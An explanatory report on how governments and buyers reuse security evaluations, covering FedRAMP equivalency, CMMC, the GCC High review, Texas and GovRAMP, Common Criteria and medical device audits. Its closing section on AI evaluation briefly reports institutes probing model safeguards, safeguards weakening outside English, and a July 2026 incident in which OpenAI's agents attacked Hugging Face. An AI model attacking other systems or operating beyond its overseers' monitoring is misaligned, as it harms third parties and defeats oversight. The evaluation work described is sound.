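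A provider seeking equivalency does not need a sponsor. It hires an assessor, closes every gap and can then sell to any contractor that accepts its evidence. It can also move at its own pace, whereas Ignyte says the government's part in an authorization often takes much longer. A company whose only customers are manufacturers has no agency customer to sponsor it, so equivalency may be the better option even though the test is stricter.

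### Every contractor reads the same file

A provider that relies on equivalency instead of FedRAMP authorization gets no public result, because FedRAMP keeps no list of equivalent services. Each contractor therefore has to ask the provider for the body of evidence, persuade it to share documents that would be useful to an attacker, and judge them itself.

Summit 7 recommended Office 365 GCC High, Microsoft's office software for government and defense customers, as a way for contractors to avoid the memo's burdens, but the product was not yet on the Marketplace as an authorized service. *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* (carleysalmon, 2024), a post by a Microsoft employee, warned contractors that assessors would ask them for the product's body of evidence and explained how to request access. FedRAMP authorized the product on December 26, 2024. After that, contractors could use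 the public listing to show that the product met the baseline and no longer had to request the evidence privately.

Agency B, which stores medical-leave files in a service that agency A sponsored, is in a much easier position than the machine shop. It gets the package through FedRAMP, whose staff have already reviewed it. The law requires B to presume the testing adequate, and FedRAMP now advises agencies not to copy a provider's vulnerabilities into their own remediation plans unless the agency must act on them. B can concentrate on whether the service suits its data. The shop must first judge whether the assessor's work is sound, with much less expertise than a federal security office has.

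Both arrangements avoid the cost of repeated testing. The assessor tests an equivalent service once a year, however many contractors use it, so 200 contractors don't need 200 penetration tests. But the contractors cannot simply adopt one another's judgment of the results. If 200 contractors each spend 40 hours reviewing the same evidence, the total is 8,000 hours, roughly a year's work for four people. Most will have little to add to what the first careful reader found, and the other 199 may not hear about a flaw that one of them notices.

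## 2024–2026: what became of the equivalency rules

In early 2024 the government was unlikely to notice when a contractor misjudged its cloud provider's body of evidence, because it relied mostly on contractors' own statements about their security. The Department of Defense (2024) reported that its inspectors at DIBCAC had assessed only 357 companies by October 2024. About 200,000 companies supply the department, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), though not all of them hold CUI. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program was supposed to send assessors to thousands more.

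### Equivalency in the CMMC rule

The department published the CMMC rule (32 CFR Part 170) on October 15, 2024. For most CUI, the rule created a way to check that contractors had the 110 safeguards their contracts already required, and added no new ones. Contractors with ordinary CUI fall under Level 2, where they either assess themselves or hire a private CMMC assessor, depending on the contract. DIBCAC assesses contractors doing the most sensitive work, at Level 3. Both levels require a new assessment every three years, and a company official must affirm each year that the company still complies.

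The CMMC rule kept the existing standard for clouds that hold CUI and made it part of the contractor's assessment. A FedRAMP-recognized assessor tests the cloud service, and a CMMC assessor examines the contractor. If the machine shop keeps its aircraft drawings in an equivalent service, its CMMC assessor asks for the provider's body of evidence, which includes the other assessor's results, and checks the controls the shop must operate.

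A contractor using an unsuitable cloud service had always been in breach of its contract, but now it could also fail an assessment it needed to pass to win its next contract.

The rule also tightened the requirements for a contractor's own servers. Contractors could previously leave security gaps open under a plan with no fixed deadline. Under CMMC they must score at least 80 percent, may not postpone certain critical requirements, and have 180 days to close the remaining gaps and pass a second assessment. These requirements are still looser than those for a FedRAMP-equivalent cloud service, which may not have any gaps open after its assessment.

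The department was more lenient with companies that hold only security data, such as logs and system settings. A firm that monitors a contractor's network for intruders might store the network's logs without seeing a drawing. The department's 2023 proposal would have made many such firms get their own CMMC certification. Under the final rule they don't need one, and the contractor's assessor examines their work as part of the contractor's own assessment. A cloud service that holds no CUI doesn't need to meet the FedRAMP Moderate baseline.

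That spares small security firms a large expense, but a firm with 200 clients could have to answer the same questions 200 times. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) offers a partial remedy for companies that manage a contractor's computers without providing a cloud service. They may choose to get certified to simplify their clients' assessments.

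### Encrypted drawings are still CUI

In November 2025 the department added an answer to a question that matters a good deal to small contractors, which is whether the machine shop can use any reputable cloud service if it encrypts its drawings before uploading them and keeps the only key. The shop might reasonably think so, because the provider cannot read the files.

The Defense Department's position is that encrypted CUI is still CUI, because encrypting it does not formally remove the control. A contractor therefore needs a FedRAMP Moderate or equivalent service even for files the provider cannot open.

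The department accepts some risks for encrypted files that it would not accept for readable ones. Encrypted files can cross ordinary commercial networks, and the equipment that carries them can stay outside the contractor's assessment. The FAQs do not explain why the rules for storage differ. One good reason is that a thief who copies a stored file has years to find the key or break the encryption. Still, a key that only the shop holds may protect the drawings better than many of the Moderate controls, and the department's answer gives the shop no credit for holding it.

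The May 2026 revision added that a company may wipe a disk before disposal by destroying the encryption key. This is consistent with the rest of the answer, because nobody can steal the key once it is destroyed.

Another answer covers companies that resell or manage cloud services. A support company that only runs an account licensed to the contractor is not a cloud provider. A support company that buys the service itself and modifies it may count as one and have to meet FedRAMP or equivalency requirements of its own.

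The Department of War still referred contractors to the December 2023 memo for the meaning of equivalency. It did not adopt the milder standard that David McKeown described in his interview, and it does not appear to have revised or replaced the memo. A February 2026 reorganization of its purchasing rules created a new part for information security, but in July the department still cited clause 252.204-7012 by its old number and said it was in force.

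### Who reads the evidence during the suspension

The department had planned to begin the second phase of CMMC, which would widely require private assessments, on November 10, 2026. On July 13 it suspended that phase and gave a task force 60 days to review the program. DefenseScoop reported that officials feared the requirement would drive companies out of defense work. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800.

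During the suspension, program managers may ask only for self-assessments, under the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*. They must remove requirements for private or DIBCAC certification from open solicitations and, over time, from existing contracts. The cloud requirement did not change because it comes from clause 252.204-7012. Under the memo, contractors still need a yearly test by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor, but they no longer need a second review by a private assessor or DIBCAC.

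| Who checks | Planned from November 2026 | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP-recognized assessor | Tests the cloud service every year | The same |
| Contractor | Reviews the body of evidence | The same |
| Private CMMC assessor | Reviews the evidence where the contract requires certification | Reviews it only if the contractor chooses to hire one |
| DIBCAC | Reviews the evidence in its own assessments | Reviews it in selected assessments |

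For most contractors, then, nobody outside the company will check whether it read the evidence correctly. The main deterrent is the False Claims Act. McGuireWoods' *DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements, launches 60-day review* (2026) warns that contractors still face liability under the Act if they misstate their compliance. That should discourage lying, but it will not help a twenty-person machine shop that misunderstands a penetration test report.

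The loss is smaller than it looks, because private assessors could not have reached most contractors quickly. The department had forecast 135 private assessments in the program's first year and 4,452 in its fourth, and GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. It would be more efficient for DIBCAC to review each provider's evidence once and let every contractor rely on the result. DIBCAC already has a template letter for such a finding.

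The Pentagon's review of CMMC could affect equivalency. The department asked companies how it might better recognize the commercial security products they already use, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said she wanted CMMC to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The department does not appear to have announced a final decision or any change to equivalency by early December.

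### Does Class C count as Moderate?

The department also does not appear to have said whether contractors may treat a 20x Class C certification as a FedRAMP Moderate authorization. Its May 2026 FAQs mention neither 20x nor Class C, and FedRAMP refers questions about equivalency to the department.

This hardly matters for older services. If an assessor tested a service against the Moderate baseline under Rev5, its new Class C label on the Marketplace is based on the same evidence.

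It is less clear whether a 20x service satisfies the clause. FedRAMP treats Class C as the counterpart of Moderate, but the 2022 law governs what agencies presume about a certification and does not bind the Defense Department's reading of its own contracts. The clause refers to the requirements of the Moderate baseline, while a 20x assessor tests security indicators instead. A cautious contracting officer could say that nobody has shown that passing those tests is equivalent to meeting the baseline.

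The provider could not easily rely on the 2023 memo either, because the memo requires a separate assessment plan and assessment report, which FedRAMP no longer asks for when it certifies a service directly. A company that has just earned a Class C certification might have to pay for a second, older kind of assessment to sell to a machine shop.

Few contractors face this problem yet, but more will after June 2027, when Rev5 closes to new providers and those providers must choose between 20x and equivalency. The department could settle the question by adding an answer to its FAQs. If it has doubts, it could compare the two standards and require testing of the differences, as GovRAMP has proposed for state governments. Until then, a contractor that wants to put CUI in a 20x service should get its contracting officer's answer in writing.

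### GCC High: five years of use before a decision

Customers came to depend on GCC High, the Microsoft office software that Summit 7 recommended to contractors, before its review was finished. In 2026 the newsroom ProPublica reconstructed the product's history from internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Some of the account comes from anonymous reviewers, but emails, minutes and a written summary of findings support its main points, and Microsoft acknowledges the long dispute.

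The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020, relying on its own evaluation and one by an assessor Microsoft had hired. The Marketplace listed the product as "in process," and FedRAMP's office began its review in April. Other agencies could use the product in the meantime.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved through each part of the service and where Microsoft encrypted it. When Microsoft said this was too difficult, the reviewers asked to begin with email alone. Months later, the company sent a paper about its encryption strategy that did not show where encryption began and ended. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided such detail. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, attributed the problem to the lack of a standard for such diagrams. His complaint has some merit, but FedRAMP had also sent Microsoft a template, and the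 reviewers said the company's diagrams never reached the level of detail the template described.

A former reviewer told ProPublica that the assessors, Coalfire and its successor, Kratos, had privately admitted in 2020 that they also could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and Microsoft says it always answered its assessors' requests. If the reviewer is right, the episode is worrying for equivalency in general, because an assessor with private doubts about a FedRAMP applicant can tell FedRAMP, but the assessor of an equivalent service has no FedRAMP reviewer to tell, and the contractor sees only the official report.

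In October 2023, FedRAMP's acting director, Brian Conrad, ended the talks after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions. He wrote that "we still lack visibility into the security gaps" and that Microsoft would have to start over. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor. Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department's chief information officer, supported him.

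Bergin was asking FedRAMP to rely on an earlier security check instead of repeating it, as FedRAMP asks agencies to do. But agencies can rely on an earlier check because FedRAMP's office has already looked for faults in it, and in this case the office's reviewers had identified specific missing evidence.

The Defense Department signed its equivalency memo the same month. Microsoft was already selling GCC High to companies such as Boeing as meeting the department's requirements. It now also offered customers the body of evidence under a non-disclosure agreement, according to carleysalmon. Some contractors worried that the missing authorization put them out of compliance, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay. But FedRAMP had not published its reservations, so a contractor that read the evidence carefully in mid-2024 probably did not know that expert reviewers had given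 up on getting answers.

Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director that summer and restarted the review with a new team, which set the diagrams aside and examined other evidence. The team got through only two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems, including with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions for further oversight and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using" the product.

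Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, had never received the second team's findings, and had since met FedRAMP's conditions. In March 2026 Paul Lorimer, the vice president for Office 365 engineering, wrote that federal customers could continue to rely on Microsoft's services "with high confidence." GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information to decide about risk, and is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough." The authorization is hard to defend even by that standard, because the reviewers' main complaint was that they lacked enough information.

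None of this proves that GCC High was insecure, because reviewers who cannot see how a system works cannot tell whether it is safe or dangerous. The Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement on the government's old data centers. By late 2024, refusing authorization would have forced agencies and weapons makers into a costly move, possibly to a worse system. Authorizing the product with conditions may have been the least bad choice left.

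The mistake came earlier, when FedRAMP let the review run for years without a deadline while agencies and contractors kept adopting the product. A refusal in 2020 would have affected mainly the Justice Department, but each new customer made a refusal more disruptive. Microsoft also had less reason to hurry because it could sell the product during the review. A time limit on "in process" listings would have helped. So would a bar on new agency customers once FedRAMP had asked for essential evidence and not received it.

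The authorization let contractors rely on the public listing even though FedRAMP's reviewers had just reported that they could not vouch for the system. FedRAMP attached its warning to the security package, which contractors no longer had to read. Agencies were in a slightly better position. The 2022 law required them to presume the package adequate, but they had the cover report and could have cited it as grounds for finding the package substantially deficient.

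In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft had used engineers based in China to maintain its government systems, including GCC High, although the department barred non-citizens from such work without a waiver. Even a careful reading of the security plan that Microsoft had given the department would not have revealed this, because the plan did not mention the engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about the arrangement before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

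FedRAMP is also short of people to enforce the conditions it set. It has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The same problem could arise with the 20x pilot products, which agencies already use. If a provider cannot meet the full rules, FedRAMP will have to decide whether to withdraw a service that agencies have come to depend on.

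## How states and other countries have accepted evaluations they did not run

The US government can order federal agencies and defense contractors, by law or by contract, to accept an assessment. US states and foreign regulators are free to refuse one, but some choose to rely on assessments they did not run. Texas accepts FedRAMP's findings about cloud services, 36 countries belong to an arrangement for recognizing each other's security certificates, and five countries' regulators use the same audits of medical device makers.

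### What GovRAMP asks of a FedRAMP provider

GovRAMP, formerly StateRAMP, is a nonprofit that verifies cloud services for state and local governments. GovRAMP's *Fast Track Program* describes a route for providers that already hold federal documents. The provider submits its federal assessment report and 90 days of monitoring data, both of which GovRAMP accepts in FedRAMP's format. According to Knox Systems' *What Is TX-RAMP?* (2026), a guide by a company that sells FedRAMP services, a provider with a Moderate authorization needs no new independent assessment, which can save it hundreds of thousands of dollars.

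GovRAMP's own staff then review the federal evidence against its requirements and ask the provider and its assessor to address any gaps. The provider pays the same GovRAMP fees as a newcomer. It also needs approval from outside the federal government, from either a chief information officer in a state, local, tribal or territorial government or a public university, or a committee of five government officials that meets monthly. A federal agency cannot sponsor the service, even one that has used it for years.

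GovRAMP sometimes cannot get all the evidence because a federal agency may restrict parts of a package, such as the list of unfixed gaps. A state, however, will want complete information before it puts data in the service. GovRAMP handles these conflicts case by case and looks for a compromise with the agency and the provider.

### How Texas accepts a FedRAMP certification

Texas goes further and accepts the judgment as well. Since 2022, when its agencies buy cloud services that handle confidential data, those services have had to comply with the state's own program, TX-RAMP. The Texas Government Code's *Cloud Computing State Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2021) requires the program to let vendors prove compliance through FedRAMP or through another state's program that Texas approves. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Responsibilities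 and Mandatory Standards*, the department running TX-RAMP "shall accept" a FedRAMP or StateRAMP authorization once it has evidence of it. The department may accept other states' certifications but does not have to.

TX-RAMP has two levels. Level 1 covers low-impact systems, and Level 2 covers moderate- and high-impact systems. The FedRAMP rows below come from the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program (TX-RAMP) Program Manual* (2023), which the department has since revised. The GovRAMP rows come from a January 2026 webinar.

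| Outside status | Status in Texas |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP Low | Level 1 |
| FedRAMP Moderate or High | Level 2 |
| FedRAMP's lighter authorization for low-impact software | None |
| FedRAMP "Ready" or "In Process" | Provisional |
| GovRAMP Core, Ready, Provisionally Authorized or Authorized | Level 2 |
| GovRAMP Progressing Security Snapshot, a series of gap reviews | Provisional |

Provisional status lets an agency sign a contract while the provider works toward full certification. A provider that gets Texas certification through another program keeps it only as long as it keeps its status in that program. According to Knox Systems, such a provider does not have to send Texas separate monitoring reports.

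Under the 2023 manual, a provider with a service in the FedRAMP Marketplace received Texas status for it without applying. Since October 30, 2024, the provider has had to file a form. At the webinar it held with Texas officials, GovRAMP (2026) told providers that there was "no automatic reciprocity" and that a listing typically took two weeks, but it still promised automatic reciprocity on its Fast Track page. Filing the form takes little work compared with a new assessment, but a provider that trusted the Fast Track page could find its product missing from the list when an agency was ready to sign.

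A Texas certification allows an agency to buy a service, but the agency can still ask for more. The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT, 2026) generally requires contractors that handle its data to complete a security questionnaire whenever it awards or renews a contract. A contractor can instead submit a SOC 2 Type II report or proof of a FedRAMP Moderate or High authorization, subject to TxDOT's review. If the review finds a shortfall, three TxDOT officials must accept the risk before the department signs the contract. GovRAMP is not among the listed substitutes, so a vendor whose GovRAMP status satisfied TX-RAMP may still have to complete the questionnaire. The University of Texas at Arlington also holds Level 2 vendors to its own security requirements.

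TxDOT can waive the questionnaire for confidential data that it has encrypted with its own keys, but the waiver does not cover TX-RAMP certification. The Defense Department does not relax its requirements for the machine shop if the shop encrypts its drawings.

By August 2026, Texas had certified more than 2,000 cloud services, according to Knox Systems. FedRAMP had about 660 certified services that summer, so most of the Texas certifications probably came through GovRAMP or the state's own review. Texas agencies would have far fewer products to choose from if the state relied on FedRAMP alone.

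Recognition is weaker in the other direction. A TX-RAMP certification does not give a provider GovRAMP status. As of July 2026, providers can use a GovRAMP assessment from the previous 12 months to meet one prerequisite for FedRAMP's entry-level Class A, but GovRAMP notes that FedRAMP's other requirements have not changed.

### The Common Criteria: certificates that cross borders

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are an international standard for describing what a security product should do and testing whether it does. Governments use the standard for products such as firewalls and encrypted drives. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, first ratified in 1999, a manufacturer can have a product certified in one member country and sell it in the others without repeating the tests.

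The manufacturer hires a licensed laboratory to test the product. A national certification body supervises the laboratory, reviews its findings and issues the certificate. Countries with such a body are "certificate-authorizing" members. "Certificate-consuming" members only recognize certificates issued by other members, so they don't need their own laboratories or certification body.

This makes the consuming countries dependent on the authorizing ones. Before a country may issue certificates under the arrangement, experts from existing authorizing members observe its certification body working on real cases. The authorizing members then reassess one another periodically. FedRAMP's office does a similar job for American agencies, but the arrangement has no central office overseeing its members.

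Most of the arrangement's growth has come from countries that accept certificates but do not issue them. In 2014 the arrangement had 26 members, and India had become the 17th to issue certificates the year before. Membership reached 36 in August 2025, and the last published count of issuers, from March 2023, was 18, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. If the number of issuers has not changed since, the number of members that only accept certificates has doubled from nine to 18.

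Two countries have stopped issuing certificates but still recognize those from other members. The United Kingdom stopped in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that testing individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole and that British manufacturers and buyers showed little demand for certification. New Zealand became a consuming member in 2021, saying that this better reflected its level of effort in a program it had shared with Australia. Relying on other members' certificates without issuing any is sensible for one country, but the arrangement would fail if too many did it, because some members have to run the laboratories and check the other issuers.

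The membership figures are evidence that governments find the arrangement worth joining, but they do not measure how often a purchasing office accepts a foreign certificate without asking for more. FedRAMP's reuse counts have the same gap.

### Why the members narrowed recognition in 2014

The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs, which measure how deeply a laboratory examines a product. At EAL2, the laboratory tests the product and studies its basic design. At EAL4, it also examines the design in detail and reads at least some of the source code. A product evaluated at a higher level is not necessarily more secure.

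Members originally recognized each other's certificates up to EAL4. Under the revision that 26 governments ratified on September 8, 2014, they recognize two kinds:

- Certificates at EAL1 or EAL2 for any product.
- Certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, with testing drawn from levels up to EAL4.

A collaborative protection profile is a list of requirements and tests for one type of product, such as a firewall. Governments, manufacturers and laboratories write it together. Without a profile, the manufacturer largely decides which security claims the laboratory tests, so two firewalls with the same EAL may have passed quite different tests.

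The members' official explanation was that they wanted "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective" results and a higher general level of security without making certified products slower to arrive or more expensive. *Programming the Evaluation Robot*, a 2012 blog post by the testing company atsec, was blunter. The post's understanding was that the members had "utterly failed" to set a common and sufficiently high standard, and that some countries had apparently stopped trusting others' certificates at the levels they used to accept.

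The company had a commercial interest in deep evaluations, and the post gives no examples of a bad certificate. But the official explanation supports the same conclusion, since the members probably would not have made comparable results a goal if they already had them. The result of a deeper evaluation depends more on how well the laboratory's staff read designs and code, and it is harder for another country to judge their work. A shared profile reduces this problem by specifying in advance what the laboratory must test.

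All the members supported shared profiles, but two objected to limiting recognition of other certificates to EAL2, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). Their objection was reasonable, because the first profiles did not appear until 2015 and many types of product had none. During a three-year transition that ended in September 2017, the members still recognized updates to certificates issued under the old rules.

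If a certificate is above the limit, other members still recognize its results up to the limit, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, Germany's information security agency. For example, if a German body certifies a firewall at EAL4 without a shared profile, a buyer in Japan can treat it as an EAL2 product. A buyer who needs assurance above EAL2 must arrange another evaluation, and atsec (2012) expected the customer to pay the full cost of any certification done outside the arrangement.

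In 2017 the members also decided that certificates should expire, and since June 2019 the arrangement's website has archived them after five years. Software changes much faster than that, so a buyer still has to check whether the version on sale is the one the laboratory tested.

Members can refuse to recognize a certificate even if it falls within the arrangement's limits. If an agency wants a product to protect classified information, its government may decline to recognize the certificate "in respect of that application only," according to the arrangement's text on the Common Criteria Portal. Governments also set their own purchasing rules. For national security systems, the United States requires many commercial products to meet a protection profile that its own certification body has approved, so a valid foreign EAL2 certificate may not be enough.

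### One audit for five medical device regulators

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), an auditor visits a company that makes medical devices, such as pacemakers or blood tests, and checks its quality system, meaning how it controls design, production, suppliers and complaints. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016 and have operated the program since 2017. Before that, a company selling in all five countries could face separate inspections that largely overlapped.

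The common standard is ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device quality systems. During the same visit, the auditor also checks any additional requirements, including unusual ones, set by regulators in the countries where the company sells. This is simpler than the Defense Department's separate review of its extra cloud controls.

The manufacturer chooses and pays a private auditing organization, just as a cloud provider chooses and pays its assessor. The regulators decide which organizations may take part, inspect their offices and observe some of their audits. Audits follow a three-year cycle, with a full audit at the start and a smaller one in each of the next two years. Auditors grade each problem from 1 to 5 and must alert the regulators within five working days if they find a grade 5 problem, more than two grade 4 problems, fraud or a threat to public health.

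The regulators receive the audit report itself, including the problems found, and each uses it differently:

| Regulator | How it uses the report | What it keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | In place of its routine inspections | Inspections prompted by a suspected problem, follow-up on violations, and inspections tied to approval of the highest-risk devices |
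| Health Canada | As the required proof of a sound quality system for Class II, III and IV devices | The license for each device |
| Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration | As part of the evidence about a manufacturer | The decision to allow a device on the market, and any further review |
| Brazil's Anvisa | In place of its own inspection when it certifies factories making Class III and IV devices | The factory's certificate and the device's registration |
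| Japan's health ministry and its device agency | To excuse a site from an on-site inspection or replace some of the paperwork | The decision whether to inspect, and approval of the device |

None of the five treats a passed audit as approval of a device. An auditor may find that a company tests every pacemaker battery properly, but the regulator still decides whether the pacemaker helps patients enough to justify its risks.

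Canada made the program compulsory on January 1, 2019. Any company that wants to sell a Class II, III or IV device there must have the audit, even if it sells nowhere else. Many manufacturers joined to keep their Canadian licenses, so participation figures are a poor measure of how much they value the program. The requirement also helped the other regulators, who could use reports on companies that might never have volunteered.

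The European Union is only an observer in the program. Its auditors may take the reports into account when they plan yearly surveillance audits, but a manufacturer cannot use a report to replace European certification.

### What the arrangements have in common

| | GovRAMP and TX-RAMP | Common Criteria | Medical device audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard | Controls published by NIST | ISO/IEC 15408, with shared profiles for some products | ISO 13485 plus national requirements |
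| Who oversees the assessors | FedRAMP or GovRAMP | National certification bodies, which check each other | The regulators |
| What a relying party can read | The security package, with exceptions | Usually a summary report | The full audit report |
| What it decides for itself | Whether to buy the service and accept the risk | Whether the product suits its purpose | Whether to allow the device and when to inspect |

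Common Criteria differs from the other arrangements in the table in how little of the evaluation a consuming country can see. That country normally sees the public certification report and the manufacturer's security claims, while the laboratory's detailed report stays with the country that issued the certificate. A Canadian official who doubts a medical device audit can read the auditor's findings, but an official in a consuming country who doubts an EAL4 certificate has much less evidence to check. This may be one reason the Common Criteria members cut back what they recognized, though they did not say so.

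For the FDA, a common standard is evidently not enough without some control over who applies it. Since February 2026, the agency's own quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, so an ordinary ISO 13485 certificate and an MDSAP audit now start from the same standard. The FDA still accepts only the MDSAP report in place of a routine inspection. An ordinary certificate can come from an auditor the FDA does not supervise, and it comes without the report.

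Texas is less strict. It accepts GovRAMP's Core status for Level 2, although Core comes before Ready on the way to a full authorization. In 2023, even Ready counted only for Level 1. Texas began accepting less thorough reviews for more sensitive systems in the same period that it stopped listing outside certifications automatically.

### Whether recognition shrinks as the stakes rise

Much of this fits the idea that governments share evaluations when little is at stake and do their own when a mistake would be serious. Common Criteria members recognize ordinary certificates only at the two lowest levels and may refuse any certificate when classified information is involved. The FDA does its own inspections when it suspects a problem. FedRAMP counts a GovRAMP assessment only toward Class A, which it designed for pilots.

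The medical device program does not fit so well. Canada requires the shared audit for Class II to IV devices but not for Class I, the least risky. Brazil uses the reports for its two highest risk classes. Both countries rely on outside auditors most for the devices that could do the most harm if defective, probably because those are made in the factories they would otherwise have to inspect themselves.

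Texas accepts FedRAMP Moderate even for high-impact systems, although FedRAMP has a stricter level for them. The Texas Department of Information Resources leaves each agency to make sure that a high-impact system has any further controls it needs, so the certificate covers less of what the agency must check than it does for other systems.

The clearest counterexample is SOG-IS, a separate agreement under which a smaller group of European governments recognized Common Criteria certificates up to EAL4 in general, and at higher levels for smart cards and similar hardware. Those products protect passports and bank payments, so the stakes were high. BSI says the members' working groups ensured a "continuous exchange of information" between them. The European Union has since begun to replace the agreement with its own certification scheme.

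Countries can therefore recognize each other's evaluations even when the stakes are high, but that recognition is harder to earn. The worldwide arrangement includes countries with very different experience and recognizes deep evaluations only where its members have agreed on the tests. The European group was smaller and its members knew each other's work, so it could accept more. A manufacturer outside Europe gained less from this, because France and Germany might accept its smart card certificate at EAL5 while Japan recognized it only at EAL2.

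## 2023–2026: AI evaluations shared among governments, developers and customers

People who rely on someone else's AI evaluation often don't know which standard the evaluator applied and can't read the report, whereas a regulator who accepts a shared audit of a pacemaker factory can do both. People have relied on others' AI evaluations for several years. OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of GPT-4 to test before its release in March 2023, and Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing AI that November.

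### Governments that tested the same models

In late 2024, the US and UK institutes jointly examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They tested the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. They published joint reports, but each institute ran its own tests. For o1, the US institute used public hacking challenges, and the UK institute added private ones. Both called their findings preliminary, and neither promised to act on the other's results.

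This overlap was easier to justify than the duplication that OMB founded FedRAMP to end. Nobody knew which hacking tasks best predicted the damage a model could do, so two different sets of tasks were more informative than one.

The institutes also joined a network that launched in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union as members. The network's joint exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a model was safe.

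In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, answering questions from a supplied document, and working in several languages. They found that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the score.

In early 2025 a larger group tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They checked whether the models refused harmful requests, and compared human grades of the answers with an AI model's grades. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people needed to check the AI model's grades.

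An exercise in mid-2025 tested agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. One part covered data leaks and fraud, and another covered hacking. The testers learned that they had to read the steps an agent took as well as its final result, since an agent may do no harm only because it misunderstood the task.

All this makes it harder for a government to cite another country's score. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that inconsistent methods still made results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The developers of Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma had published their weights, so any member of the network could repeat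 the tests on those models. Outsiders need Anthropic's help to repeat tests on Claude and OpenAI's help to repeat them on o1.

In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", with Britain as its coordinator. Anthropic has described giving both governments access for ongoing testing, and values their knowledge of national security threats.

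Governments also draw on outside groups. The most prominent is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do. METR says it is a partner of the British institute, belongs to a consortium that NIST set up, and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models. METR (2026) reported in June that at least one government unit uses Hawk, its free software for running large numbers of evaluations.

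Common software could remove some of the differences in setup that caused problems in the network's first exercise. But any error in the software would affect everyone who used it, and two governments that got the same wrong answer might take their agreement as confirmation.

### From approval to redaction

When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies, that the US and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested it. The testers had early versions and candidates for release. OpenAI reported findings in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

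Readers of such a card depended heavily on the developer. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved its assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it printed extracts from its contracts. Assessors needed written approval before publishing anything, and confidential information included any output from a model still unreleased on the planned publication date. An assessor who found something alarming in a model that OpenAI then kept for internal use would have needed permission to tell anyone.

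Several groups published their own reports under these terms, and OpenAI said it never made payment depend on the result. But a reader who saw no criticism could not tell whether the assessor had found no problem or lacked permission to describe one.

The timing of the tests was a separate weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, is too late. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and much of the risk depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The problem arose too early in development for any test of a finished product to catch it.

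In September, after details of that attack became public, Anthropic promised to bring evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access." Both companies cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on October 15. Six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories.

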